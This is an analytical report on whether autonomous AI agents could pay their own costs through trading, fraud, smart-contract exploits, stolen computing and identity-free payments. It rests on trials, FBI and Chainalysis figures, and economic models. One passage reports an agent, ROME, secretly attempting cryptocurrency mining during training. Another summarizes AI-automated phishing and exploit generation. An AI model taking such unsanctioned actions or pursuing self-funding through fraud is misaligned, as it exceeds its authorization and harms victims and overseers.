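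The agent's tools do not give it an advantage either, since its rivals can buy the same ones. The newsletter article *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?* notes that even brokers such as Robinhood now let customers trade through AI agents.

When many traders use the same model, they may buy the same things at the same time. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day trading event called DX Terminal Pro. Users gave 3,505 agents real cryptocurrency to trade, and all the agents ran on one Qwen model. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. The agents did not communicate, but each purchase made the token look more popular to the others. The last agents to buy paid a price that earlier buyers had pushed up.

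A small agent might do better where large funds don't compete. An article on the website of the broker Interactive Brokers advises traders to ask who is losing money on the other side of a trade and why they will keep doing so. It attributes lasting advantages to doing what other traders can't or won't do, for example because the opportunity is too small for them. A mispricing worth $3,000 a year would not interest a billion-dollar fund, but it would pay for an agent that costs 30 cents an hour to run. The argument is sound, but none of the trials below identified such an opportunity.

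### Crypto funds that call themselves agents

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, May 2026) found 1,035 crypto projects that claimed to offer AI investment agents and examined ten in detail. Only three traded pooled money. Five gave advice or simulated trades, and two used passive strategies such as moving deposits to wherever they earned the most interest. For the three active traders, public records did not show whether software or a person had started each trade. The developers of one of them, Eliza, told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

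Most of these projects also had too little capital to earn much. Eliza's fund held $138,957 at the end of November 2025, down from a peak of about $23 million. A 5 percent annual excess return on that amount would be worth 79 cents an hour. Another of the three, Axelrod, never held more than $2,244, so the same return would be worth at most $112 a year.

Yu and colleagues also calculated gains and losses for 11 projects on the Solana blockchain. By early 2026, the projects' own funds had gained $34.3 million in total, although part of this was the quoted value of small tokens that would be hard to sell in quantity. People who had bought the projects' coins had lost $191.7 million.

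The top 1 percent of profitable wallets (2,590 of 259,016) took 81.4 percent of all gains, or $1.81 billion, an average of about $700,000 each. Yu and colleagues did not identify the owners, but they consider the pattern consistent with early insiders and large investors taking most of the value. These wallets belonged to buyers of the coins, not to trading agents, so their gains came from speculation about agents and are not evidence of how well agents trade.

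Of the 925,323 wallets, 62 percent lost money. The median return was zero on two of the 11 platforms, and the median loss was less than $30 on the other nine, although the paper describes median returns as negative on every platform.

### Trading contests with real money

Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, is a more direct test because the models make the trades themselves. In the first season, which ended on 3 November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade crypto futures for about 17 days. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received price data and its account balance every two or three minutes and could then open a position, close one or do nothing. The models could also use leverage to take positions larger than their accounts.

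According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four models finished with between $4,126 and $5,799. Qwen made a profit of about $5.50 an hour, just enough to cover an agent that costs $5 an hour to run. Together, the six models lost 30 percent of their money, or about $7 per agent-hour, before inference costs.

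Leverage caused large swings in the results. On 20 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was up 23 percent and held positions worth more than seven times its account. A 1 percent fall in the coins it held would have cost it more than 7 percent of its account. It finished the season down 42 percent.

In the next round, eight models traded US technology shares for two weeks in four contests with different rules, again with $10,000 each. A Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of their capital overall. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 produced four of the six profits. It gained 12 percent on average, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. Qwen, which won the first round, did not make the top three.

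Trading costs explain part of the losses. In Nof1's early test runs, models took many small profits that fees then erased, so Nof1 told them to make fewer, larger trades. In DX Terminal Pro, each trade incurred a fee of 2.3 percent of its value, so a token had to rise by nearly 5 percent before an agent could sell it at a profit. Over three weeks, fees on about $20 million of trades came to roughly $460,000, or $131 per agent.

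Human owners also set the DX agents' strategy, which an independent agent would have to do itself. Owners who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who just asked the agent to pick winners. The most successful active group was the 87 owners who adjusted the settings and never used the chat, and 41 percent of them made a profit. Barton and colleagues did not assign owners to groups at random, so the more careful owners may have differed in other ways.

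Some tests have had better results. *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live benchmark covering shares and cryptocurrencies, concludes that agents can trade profitably and often beat holding the asset. But the same agent design lost 39 percent on Tesla shares with one model and gained 22 percent with another, and no agent or model did best across all assets. Yu and colleagues cite a four-month test on large US companies in which most agents failed to beat buying and holding.

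Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that handing a language model money and letting it trade is "not a thing yet". His company sells a system for building trading agents, so he has a commercial reason to say that models need one.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. A price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 percent, and a trader makes money by finding prices that are wrong. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days. The models could search the web and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes.

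All six models lost money, between 16.0 and 30.8 percent. The average loss was $2,395, or $1.75 an hour before inference costs. A model's results were not related to how many searches it ran or how many tokens it used.

The gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents. A model that bought at 50 cents and could only sell at 48 immediately lost 4 percent. The models made an average of 486 trades, often selling before the event was decided. If each model had bought and sold 243 positions of $250 (an assumed size), a 4 percent gap would have cost it $2,430, about as much as the average loss. Poor forecasts also contributed to the losses. Weather contracts made up at least 71 percent of every model's settled positions, and the least accurate model was right on 16 percent of its weather bets.

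The same models also traded real money on a second exchange, Polymarket, for four weeks and lost only 1.1 percent on average. They could choose from all the markets on Polymarket instead of a fixed list. They may have chosen better, or prices may have been more favourable, but they also traded much less, with about 17 trades a day in total compared with 51 on Kalshi. One model made no trades on Polymarket.

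The best return came from a three-day test with simulated money, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6 percent on Polymarket. If that gain compounded every three days, $10,000 would grow to more than $12 million in a year. Zhang and colleagues consider three days too short to support any conclusion.

### How long it takes to rule out luck

The number of months needed to tell a real edge from chance is approximately

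months = 12 × (1.96 × volatility ÷ excess return)²

Volatility is the standard deviation of the agent's yearly excess return, or how widely that return varies. The factor 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95 percent confidence level.

| Yearly excess return | 5% volatility | 15% volatility | 30% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 months | 415 months | 1,660 months |
| 10% | 12 months | 104 months | 415 months |
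| 20% | 3 months | 26 months | 104 months |

An agent with a 5 percent edge and 15 percent volatility would need nearly 35 years of results to have an even chance of passing the test, and twice as long to have an 80 percent chance. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model would be obsolete before anyone could confirm a modest edge.

The live trials are all much shorter than the required lengths in the table, and tests on past prices can't substitute for the missing years. The training data for a 2026 model includes how markets moved in 2020, so a test on 2020 prices would partly measure what the model memorized.

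| Trial | Length | Trading accounts | Accounts in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, crypto | 17 days | 6 | 2 |
| Alpha Arena, shares | 2 weeks | 32 | 6 |
| DX Terminal Pro | 21 days | 3,505 | 41% in the best active group |
| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | 57 days | 6 | 0 |
| Prediction Arena, Polymarket | 4 weeks | 5 that traded | 0 |

Luck is harder to rule out when we look only at the winner. In Alpha Arena's first season, the six models' returns averaged −30 percent, with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. If all six had been equally skilled, the best would still have gained about 14 percent on average by chance, which is not far below the 22 percent that Qwen gained.

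Grok 4.20 made a profit in all four contests, which looks more impressive. If each result had a 19 percent chance of being profitable, as the overall record suggests, the chance that at least one of eight models would profit in all four would be about 1 percent. That calculation assumes the contests were independent, but they appear to have covered the same two weeks and the same kind of shares. A single lucky choice of shares could therefore have made a model profitable in all four.

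A better test is whether the winning model can profit again. A version of Grok 4.20 took part in Prediction Arena a month later and was up 15.5 percent after 25 days. Several related bets then lost money together, and it finished the 57 days down 20 percent. This does not prove that its earlier profits were luck, because weather contracts and technology shares require different skills, but it gives no sign of general trading skill.

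The evidence of losses on Kalshi is stronger. All six models lost similar amounts of money overall, and all six lost money in both halves of the trial. Their results aren't six independent tests because they traded many of the same contracts, but bad luck alone probably doesn't explain the losses.

Prediction markets allow faster tests because each settled bet is a separate result. With equal bets at even odds, confirming an average gain of 5 percent per bet takes about 1,540 bets, or five months at ten a day. The Kalshi trial produced about 117 settled positions per model, enough to detect an average gain of about 18 percent or more per bet. Related bets, such as several on the same day's weather, provide less evidence than the same number of independent bets.

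In *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, calls public results so far "indistinguishable from random". Like Sigil Wen, he expects anyone with a successful trading agent to keep it secret. If an agent is built from public tools and there is no long record or specific reason to expect an advantage, the best estimate is that its excess return is zero before trading costs and negative after them.

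### Competing on speed

Arbitrage and market making seem to require no forecasting, but both depend on reacting before others do. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it at the same moment where it costs more. Market making means offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and keeping the difference. Both can produce many small profits, which would make skill easier to confirm.

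Suppose a coin costs $100.00 on one exchange and $100.30 on another, and each trade costs 0.1 percent. The first trader to act makes about 10 cents per coin, and those trades close the gap. A slower trader who buys and finds the gap gone has to sell at the purchase price and loses about 20 cents in fees. A trader therefore makes money overall only by being first in more than two-thirds of its attempts.

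A slow market maker has a similar problem. If it offers to buy a prediction contract at 49 cents and sell at 51, it earns about 1 cent on an ordinary trade. When news raises the contract's value to 60 cents, a faster trader can buy at 51 before the market maker withdraws its offer. The market maker then loses 9 cents, about what it earns on nine ordinary trades.

High-frequency trading firms react in microseconds, while a language model usually takes seconds to answer. The agents in Alpha Arena made decisions every few minutes, and those in Prediction Arena acted on prices fetched at the start of each cycle. An agent could instead write a conventional program to do the trading and check on it occasionally, which would also reduce its inference costs. But that program would compete with those of specialised firms, which put their computers next to the exchange's and often pay lower fees.

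Those firms can use language models too. In *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*, the trading firm Optiver says it gave models the exam it sets its interns, and calls the models surprisingly good at learning the basics.

Blockchains add another difficulty, because anyone can watch an agent's wallet. Yu and colleagues warn that other traders can anticipate its trades and buy first, much as snipers did with the first Spore.fun coins. Software can also race to take money from faulty crypto contracts, but that is theft, so the proceeds don't belong in an estimate of trading profit.

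An agent would have a better chance in small markets that specialised firms ignore. But these markets have few traders, and Zhang and colleagues found that their models' orders often failed because nobody would trade at the specified price.

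## Estimating income from fraud and theft

A thief doesn't need capital, as a legitimate trader does, or a product that customers want. An estimate of what agents could take in therefore has to include crime, even though no trial has tested an agent's criminal income with real money. The usual starting point is the total that victims report losing. An entrant's yearly income can be estimated as

income = L × m × r × (1 − w) − operating cost − cost of interruptions

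Here L is victims' total losses, m is the entrant's share of them, r is the part of each loss that the criminal receives, and w is the cut that money launderers take. Published figures exist for L and partly for r, but m and w are mostly guesswork.

### What the loss totals count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses at $20.877 billion for 2025, up 26 percent in a year, based on about a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Online fraud accounted for $17.7 billion, nearly half of it investment fraud. The total includes only reported losses, and CyberScoop points out that an unknown number of victims never report theirs. FBI analysts adjust some of the amounts and remove duplicates where they can. The total estimates what victims lost, which may differ from what criminals gained.

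Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, adds up payments into crypto wallets that it has linked to scams. ForkLog reports that the company's total for 2025 is $14 billion so far and is projected to exceed $17 billion. The total grows because Chainalysis keeps identifying wallets after the year ends. It raised its 2024 figure from $9.9 billion to $12 billion, or 21 percent, and the same percentage increase would bring the 2025 total to about $17 billion. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) explains that tracing companies report only what they can establish with more than 99 percent accuracy, so their totals are probably too low.

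The two totals overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. Losses reported to the FBI in complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency came to $11.4 billion, mostly from Americans. That is 81 percent of the worldwide total Chainalysis had recorded, which suggests that the company has missed a large share of the losses, that victims overstate them, or both.

### From a victim's loss to a criminal's income

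Banks and police recover some of the money before the criminal can use it. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze funds in 3,900 cases, and the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58 percent. But those cases were few and unusual, with an average attempted theft of about $298,000. The frozen money equals only 3.3 percent of all reported losses. Counting only freezes, r could be as low as 0.42 for a large theft that the victim reports quickly and as high as 0.97 for a typical theft.

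Laundering costs are harder to find. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, of which Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion. Both figures are amounts laundered, not the fees launderers charged.

The ledger below is for an entrant who takes one-millionth of the $17.7 billion. It assumes that 60 percent of each loss reaches the criminal, that launderers keep 20 percent of that, and that the agent costs $1 an hour. It also assumes a 10 percent chance each month of an interruption that costs $500 in lost funds and new set-up work.

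| Line | Dollars a month | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' losses | +1,475 | +1,475 |
| Frozen or otherwise not received | −590 | +885 |
| Laundering | −177 | +708 |
| Operating cost | −730 | −22 |
| Interruptions | −50 | −72 |

If the criminal received 97 percent of each loss, the agent would make a profit of about $365 a month. At 42 percent, it would lose about $284 a month. To break even on the assumptions in the table, the agent would have to cause losses of $19,500 a year, or $92,500 if it cost $5 an hour to run.

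The average reported case of online fraud involves a loss of about $39,000, so the cheaper agent could cover its costs with one such case every two years. However, a small number of very large losses raise that average, so a typical case would bring in less. For example, about one in ten people whose complaints mentioned cryptocurrency lost more than $100,000. The calculation also assumes that a newcomer would get a share of the money from fraud.

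### Why easy fraud should pay badly

*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) argues that newcomers to phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords, should expect to earn very little. It compares phishing to fishing in the open sea, since anyone can take part in either. If phishing paid better than other work, more people would take it up, and the average income would fall until it paid no better.

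Sharing a fixed sum among more phishers would be enough to produce this result, but Herley and Florêncio argue that the sum also shrinks. Money that one phisher steals is no longer there for the next, and victims who have lost money become more careful with the rest. Beyond a certain point, more effort reduces the total that all phishers steal.

Suppose fraudsters take an average of $20 an hour when there are very few of them, and the average falls by 1 cent for every 1,000 total hours they work each week. New people join until the average equals the cost of an hour's effort, including what they could have earned elsewhere.

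| Cost of an hour's effort | Total hours a week | Total takings a week |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1,000,000 | $10.0 million |
| $5 | 1,500,000 | $7.5 million |
| $1 | 1,900,000 | $1.9 million |

Nobody makes a profit on average in any of the three rows. If one fraudster cut the cost from $5 to $1 while everyone else still paid $5, that person would make $4 an hour. Once others copied the method, the advantage would disappear and total takings would fall by three-quarters, even though fraudsters were working longer hours. In Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley says that "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs".

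When agents are the cheapest entrants into fraud, average takings fall to the cost of running one. An agent that lives by fraud then only breaks even on average, so it will eventually run out of money.

A large volume of fraud is weak evidence that the average fraudster makes money. Herley and Florêncio suggest that phishers overestimate their prospects because they hear stories of easy money, as prospectors did in a gold rush. Newcomers can replace those who give up, so phishing continues even if nobody stays in it for long. Experienced criminals may do better by selling services to the newcomers.

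The argument also doesn't rule out large incomes for a few people. *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (Schneier, 2012) quotes a later essay by the same two researchers, in which they say that some criminals do well while most struggle for low profits. If one fraudster in 100 makes $900,000 and the other 99 share $100,000, the average income is $10,000, but a typical fraudster makes about $1,000.

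### The trouble with loss surveys

By 2008, surveys had found enormous losses from fraud. Herley and Florêncio answer this objection by arguing that the surveys were unreliable. One of their two main reasons is that victims are more likely than other people to answer a survey about fraud. If victims are five times as likely to respond and few people are victims, the survey will overstate the number of victims almost fivefold.

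A few large claims can also distort the average loss, which the surveys applied to the whole population. In a US government survey of identity theft, one person reported losing $485,000, but the interview record did not support the claim. Including it would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. Another survey's estimate of $367 million in phishing losses was based on about three victims.

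Herley and Florêncio made their own estimate of yearly US phishing losses:

0.37% of web users × ½ × 165 million users × $200 = $61 million

The $61 million estimate of phishing losses starts from the share of users who typed a password into a phishing site, which was measured from behaviour instead of survey answers. The researchers guessed that half of these users had an account broken into, and used one survey's median loss of $200 for each. Their result was about a fiftieth of that survey's own estimate, and they warn that it could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Another study had counted 113,000 participants in an underground market. Divided among them, $61 million comes to $540 each, enough to run a $1-an-hour agent for 22 days. The total is probably too low, however, because the median doesn't reflect rare large losses, which are also income for criminals.

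These criticisms apply only partly to the 2025 figures. The FBI adds up complaints rather than extrapolating from a sample, so one exaggerated loss of $485,000 adds $485,000 to the total, not $12 billion. People may still exaggerate their losses, but other victims don't report theirs, which lowers the total.

The rise in reported losses is harder to reconcile with the open-access argument. Losses grew from about $4.2 billion in 2020 to five times that in 2025, while fraud presumably became easier. Some of the increase may be due to more complete reporting, and some to the spread of cryptocurrency, which gave fraudsters more money to target.

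The most lucrative frauds have also been harder to enter than phishing. According to the FBI, organised groups in Southeast Asia run most crypto investment scams, often with forced labour. A newcomer could not easily copy such an operation. Phishing, which almost anyone can attempt, fits the argument better. It accounted for 19 percent of complaints in 2025 but only 1 percent of losses, an average of about $1,100 per complaint. This comparison is also imperfect, because the FBI assigns each complaint to only one type of crime, so a phishing email that leads to a fraudulent bank transfer may be counted as another type.

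### Whether AI raises the takings

AI could help a fraudster by making each attempt cheaper or by persuading more people. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested both with 101 volunteers. Of those who received a personalized email written by AI, 54 percent clicked on the link. Emails by human experts did equally well, while only 12 percent clicked on the link in a generic message. According to the paper's cost model, automation could make such campaigns up to 50 times as profitable when they reached a large audience.

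The experiment recorded real clicks, but nobody lost money, so the profits had to be calculated. Many people who click on a link would stop before paying. The model also treats the response rate as fixed, whereas Herley and Florêncio expect it to fall as more attackers join in.

Both claims could be right. Suppose one personal message in 1,000 leads to a payment of $1,000, so each message brings in $1 on average. If a person needs $10 worth of time to write a message, it isn't worth sending. If a model writes it for 10 cents, the sender makes an average of 90 cents, and others will soon start sending messages too. Once recipients have become wary enough that only one message in 10,000 succeeds, each brings in 10 cents on average, which only covers the cost of writing it. Heiding and colleagues measured conditions near the start of this process, and the open-access argument describes the end.

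Chainalysis compared scam operations with and without payments to sellers of AI tools. Those with payments averaged $3.2 million per operation and 35.1 transfers a day, compared with $719,000 and 3.89 transfers for those without, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. The article attributes the gap to AI tools, which removed the need for trained staff to hold every conversation, and concludes that the operations reached more people and persuaded a larger share of them.

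The figures support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Operations that bought AI tools had nine times as many transfers but only 4.5 times the revenue. If both groups ran for about the same length of time, each transfer was worth half as much. The number of people who refused to pay is unknown, so the figures cannot show whether the success rate rose. Large operations may also be more likely to buy AI tools, in which case the tools would explain less of the difference. The $719,000 average is a poor guide to what a newcomer would earn, because it covers only operations large or careless enough for Chainalysis to identify and does not deduct wages, laundering or other costs.

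In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the gap arises because investment fraud, which causes unusually large losses, makes up a larger share of the complaints that mention AI. The table compares average losses within each type of crime.

| Type of fraud | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI |
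|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $123,000 | $224,000 |
| Investment | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Technical support | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| Government impersonation | $24,600 | $27,200 |

Losses were higher in three types of fraud and lower in the other two. The largest difference, in frauds that use fake or hijacked business email, is based on only 135 complaints. Many victims do not know whether the fraudster used AI, so both columns probably include cases with and without it. At most, the complaints suggest that AI has not yet multiplied what a fraudster takes from each victim, and they don't show how much cheaper it has become to find victims.

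All of these figures describe people using AI. Those people supplied the plan, the accounts and the means of cashing out, which an independent agent would have to supply itself. A low estimate of income also does not mean the harm would be small, because even a fraudster who earns nothing can damage trust in email and online commerce. Herley and Florêncio regard that loss of trust as more serious than the stolen money.

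### Flaws in crypto contracts

Some programs on a blockchain, known as smart contracts, hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. A flaw in the rules can let an outsider take the money without having to deceive anyone. The expected profit from checking one contract is

share of contracts with a usable flaw × average amount taken − cost of checking

Two research groups have estimated these quantities in simulation, where agents worked on copies of the blockchain and took no real money. The figure in the title of Anthropic's December 2025 study, *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, comes from a test on contracts that human thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. All of those contracts had a known flaw, whereas a thief would first have to find the flawed contracts among many sound ones, so the $4.6 million shows what the models can do but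 is weak evidence of what they would earn.

In a second test, the agents checked 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws and found two flaws worth $3,694 in total. For GPT-5, checking cost an average of $1.22 per contract, or $3,476 overall. That left a simulated profit of $218, which a 6 percent laundering fee would have eliminated.

The agents found only two flaws, so the profit could easily have been much higher or lower. The 95 percent range for the expected number of finds in a sample of this size is about 0.24 to 7.2. At the same average value per flaw, takings would range from about $450 to $13,300, against the same cost of $3,476. There was also competition, as a real attacker used one of the flaws to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it.

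Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, tested a system called A1. It succeeded on 17 of 27 contracts with known flaws, and each run cost between 1 cent and $3.59. Its simulated takings were up to $9.33 million, but $8.59 million of that, or 92 percent, came from a single contract. The average is therefore misleading here too, and an agent with a small reserve could run out of money long before it found a valuable flaw.

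Gervais and Zhou also compare attackers with defenders who look for flaws in return for a reward. They calculate that if one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, searching becomes profitable for an attacker once the average flaw is worth $6,000, but for a defender only at $60,000. The defender's threshold is higher because the reward is 10 percent of the money at risk, while the attacker takes all of it.

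The owner of a contract is in a better position than the reward hunter. Finding a flaw saves the owner the whole amount, so checking breaks even at about $6,000, the same as for the attacker, who also has to launder the proceeds. An owner can check before putting any money into the contract and check again when a better model appears. If most owners did this, attackers would be left with the contracts of those who didn't. The attacker's tenfold advantage over the reward hunter is therefore a reason for owners to check their own contracts rather than rely on outsiders, but it doesn't make the attacker's income secure. Both studies used models from 2025, and later models would change the cost of checking and the number of flaws each side finds.

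### Stolen computing

An agent could also try to break even by stealing the computing power it runs on. This reduces its inference cost to zero because the victim pays instead.

The amounts stolen can be large. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves had stolen one of its access keys in March and used it to run AI models for three weeks. The credits they used would have cost about $600,000, though the model developer had given them to METR for free. At $5 an hour per agent, that amount would have kept 238 agents running continuously for three weeks. The thieves were people, and it is not known what they earned, if anything, from the stolen computing.

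In another case, thieves used about $82,000 of Google's AI services in roughly two days. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that the victim, a small company in Mexico, normally spent about $180 a month.

The value to a single agent depends on how long the access lasts. At $5 an hour, two days of free computing would save it $240 and three weeks would save it $2,520. The agent would have to subtract the cost of obtaining the access, including failed attempts, and would incur that cost again each time a victim noticed. Owners can shorten the access with spending limits and alerts, and METR has since added alerts where it can. An agent with no other source of computing would stop running when the access ended.

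Free computing doesn't produce revenue either. Even with it, Bottleneck Labs' seven agents would have had no sales, and Andon Market would have lost money. Stolen computing would help most in a business where inference is nearly the whole cost and income falls just short of covering it. An agent would also have to pay for anything it couldn't steal, and receiving money without a legal identity has its own costs.

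One agent has tried to make money directly from someone else's computing power. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba caught its agent, ROME, trying to mine cryptocurrency during training, though nobody had asked it to. Mining means earning coins by performing calculations for a blockchain. The attempt set off security alarms, and the researchers tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training.

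Mining is unlikely to support an agent that pays for its own hardware. If mining on a rented processor earned more than the rent, more people would rent processors to mine until competition removed the profit, just as new phishers would remove the profit from phishing. Mining on someone else's hardware avoids this problem because the thief gains from any coin, even if the electricity costs the owner more than the coin is worth. But ROME ran on its developers' hardware at their expense, and the researchers did not report that it earned anything or used money to keep itself running.

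## The cost of earning and spending without a legal identity

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot own property or make a binding contract, and a dissatisfied customer cannot sue it. This hardly mattered in the business trials, because a sponsor had already signed the lease or opened the bank account. An agent without a sponsor pays a fixed cost before it can use the ordinary payment system, and intermediaries keep a percentage of what it receives. Customers also pay less to a seller they cannot take to court.

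### Where a payment meets an identity check

The table follows the money from a customer who orders a report, through the agent, to the company that sells the agent its computing.

| Step | What requires a legal person | Resulting charge |
|---|---|---|
| The customer orders the report | A contract that a court would enforce | Discount |
| The customer pays by card | The seller's account with a card processor | Fixed cost and percentage |
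| The money reaches a bank | The bank account | Fixed cost |
| The customer pays in stablecoins instead | Nothing on receipt, but exchanges ask before converting them to dollars | Percentage |
| The agent buys computing | Usually the provider's customer account | Fixed cost or higher price |

As Xu explains, banks ask for a passport or similar document, and card networks require a business to have a legal registration and a tax number. Even if a company is registered for the agent, it still depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

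Meow, which supplied the bank account in Bottleneck Labs' 24-hour trial, now lets an agent form a company and apply for an account from a single prompt. According to *How Meow Built Agentic Banking and Agent Payment Rails, with Brandon Arvanaghi* (Valliani, 2026), the account is still in the name of a person or company and needs the usual compliance approval. An agent could hold an account itself only if Congress changed the law. Meow would gain customers from such a change, so it has little reason to exaggerate the restriction.

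Even an agent with a borrowed identity can have trouble paying. Card and login problems three times stopped Bottleneck Labs' agent from paying a testing service $99.50, so it emailed the service to ask how to pay by bank transfer. None of these failures was caused by an identity check, and a better set-up would have prevented at least two of them. But failed attempts still cost money. At about $14.50 an hour, two hours of them would have added $29 to the purchase.

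In August 2026, Patrick McKenzie, who writes about payments, relayed an email whose sender claimed to be an AI agent that could not get paid. This is weak evidence, since a person could have written the email, but the complaint is consistent with the rules above, under which an agent can find a willing customer and still have no account for the customer to pay into.

### Why cards don't work for small payments

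Jin and colleagues cite Stripe's standard rate for online card payments in the US, 2.9 percent plus 30 cents. A seller therefore keeps

0.971 × price − $0.30

and loses money on any sale below about 31 cents.

| Price | Card fee | Fee as a share of price | Seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 30.1 cents | 1,503% | −28.1 cents |
| 31 cents | 30.9 cents | 99.7% | 0.1 cents |
| $1 | 32.9 cents | 33% | 67.1 cents |
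| $20 | 88 cents | 4.4% | $19.12 |
| $200 | $6.10 | 3.1% | $193.90 |

The x402 payments that Jin and colleagues counted averaged 5.5 cents. Card fees on all of them would have come to about $3.5 million, more than five times the total value of the payments. Ling and colleagues estimated network fees for x402 that work out to about a quarter of a cent per payment. Stablecoin payments also arrive sooner than card payments, which commonly take one to three business days to settle. Running an agent that costs $1 an hour would cost $24 to $72 in that time.

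This is a good argument for stablecoins when the payment is a few cents. It doesn't show that sellers of cheap services must use them, because a customer could pay $10 by card in advance for 500 requests at 2 cents each. The card fee would then be 59 cents, or about a tenth of a cent per request. However, the customer would have to trust a seller nobody can identify with the unspent balance.

The saving is small for larger sales. Avoiding the card fee on a $200 job saves $6.10, and the customer may not want to pay in stablecoins. Meow's chief executive, Brandon Arvanaghi, doubts that Americans will use stablecoins for everyday purchases because "people like their cash back". He thinks they are more useful for very small payments and payments between countries.

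An agent can spend stablecoins directly if its computing provider accepts them. Otherwise, someone has to convert them to dollars, which again requires an identity check. An estimate should therefore add a conversion fee to the share of costs that the agent must pay in ordinary money, and state who would hold the account.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

A card customer who receives nothing can ask the bank to reverse the charge, but an x402 buyer can get a settled payment back only if the seller chooses to return it. Jin and colleagues found that developers whose x402 software delivered work without being paid typically fixed the problem by withholding the service until the payment settled. This protects the seller, but the buyer has to pay first with no guarantee of receiving the service.

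*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models as buyers. The agents spent real stablecoins on data from simulated sellers, some of which set traps. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, it paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Nine of the 12 models fell for a trap at least once. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it met, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

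These rates don't show how common fraud is, because the researchers designed the traps. The researchers also work for BlockRun, which sells access to models, and they ran each model only once on each task. Still, the three best models passed 79 of 80 payment tasks, so a careful buyer can avoid most double charges and inflated prices. A bad report is harder to guard against, because the buyer can't judge it before paying.

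Xu proposes escrow as a substitute for the courts. A program on the blockchain holds the customer's money and releases it when the agent proves that it has done the work. This suits a calculation that another program can check, but a person has to decide whether a market report is good enough, and somebody has to pay that person.

Xu's other substitute is a public record of the agent's past work, which the agent would lose by cheating. The ERC-8004 standard already provides such records on several blockchains. Xiong and colleagues conclude that its reputation system, as currently deployed, "cannot function as a trust signal". Reviewers use scales that can't be compared, a single review can move the overall score, and few reviews refer to a transaction that anyone can verify. Reputations are also cheap to fake or destroy on all three blockchains in the study, not only on Base.

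| Blockchain | Median cost to fake or destroy a reputation | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no valid reviews left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 5.5 cents | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 0.42 cents | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 0.27 cents | 90.6% | 86.8% |

The last column shows the result of removing the flagged reviewers. Ethereum does better than the other two because most rated agents there keep at least one review, but a reputation that costs 5.5 cents is still a poor guarantee. A seller who kept a customer's $20 and delivered nothing could buy more than 360 new reputations on Ethereum, or about 7,400 on Base. A rival can also ruin an honest agent's record for the same few cents.

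The standard also provides for independent checks of an agent's work, which might be more reliable, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of these checks on the three blockchains. The standard also lets an agent's identity be transferred to a new owner, so a customer would need to check whether the agent still has the owner it had when it earned its reviews.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents taking economically significant actions be legally required to act through a registered entity, called an A-corp. Businesses would have to check the A-corp's credentials before dealing with its agents, and those that didn't could share the liability. Registered agents would presumably not have to discount their work as much, because customers would have someone to sue. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system. A lighter version would apply only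 in high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare.

### A profit that becomes a loss

With the three charges included, an agent breaks even over a month when

(1 − d) × (1 − f) × R − g × n − A ÷ T ≥ C

R is what an identifiable seller would charge for the month's work, and d is the discount customers demand. Intermediaries take a share f of each payment plus a flat fee g on each of n payments. A is the fixed cost of access, and T is the number of months the agent keeps that access. C is the operating cost, excluding transaction fees so that they aren't counted twice.

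The discount depends on how much worse the customer expects the deal to be:

d = q + k ÷ P

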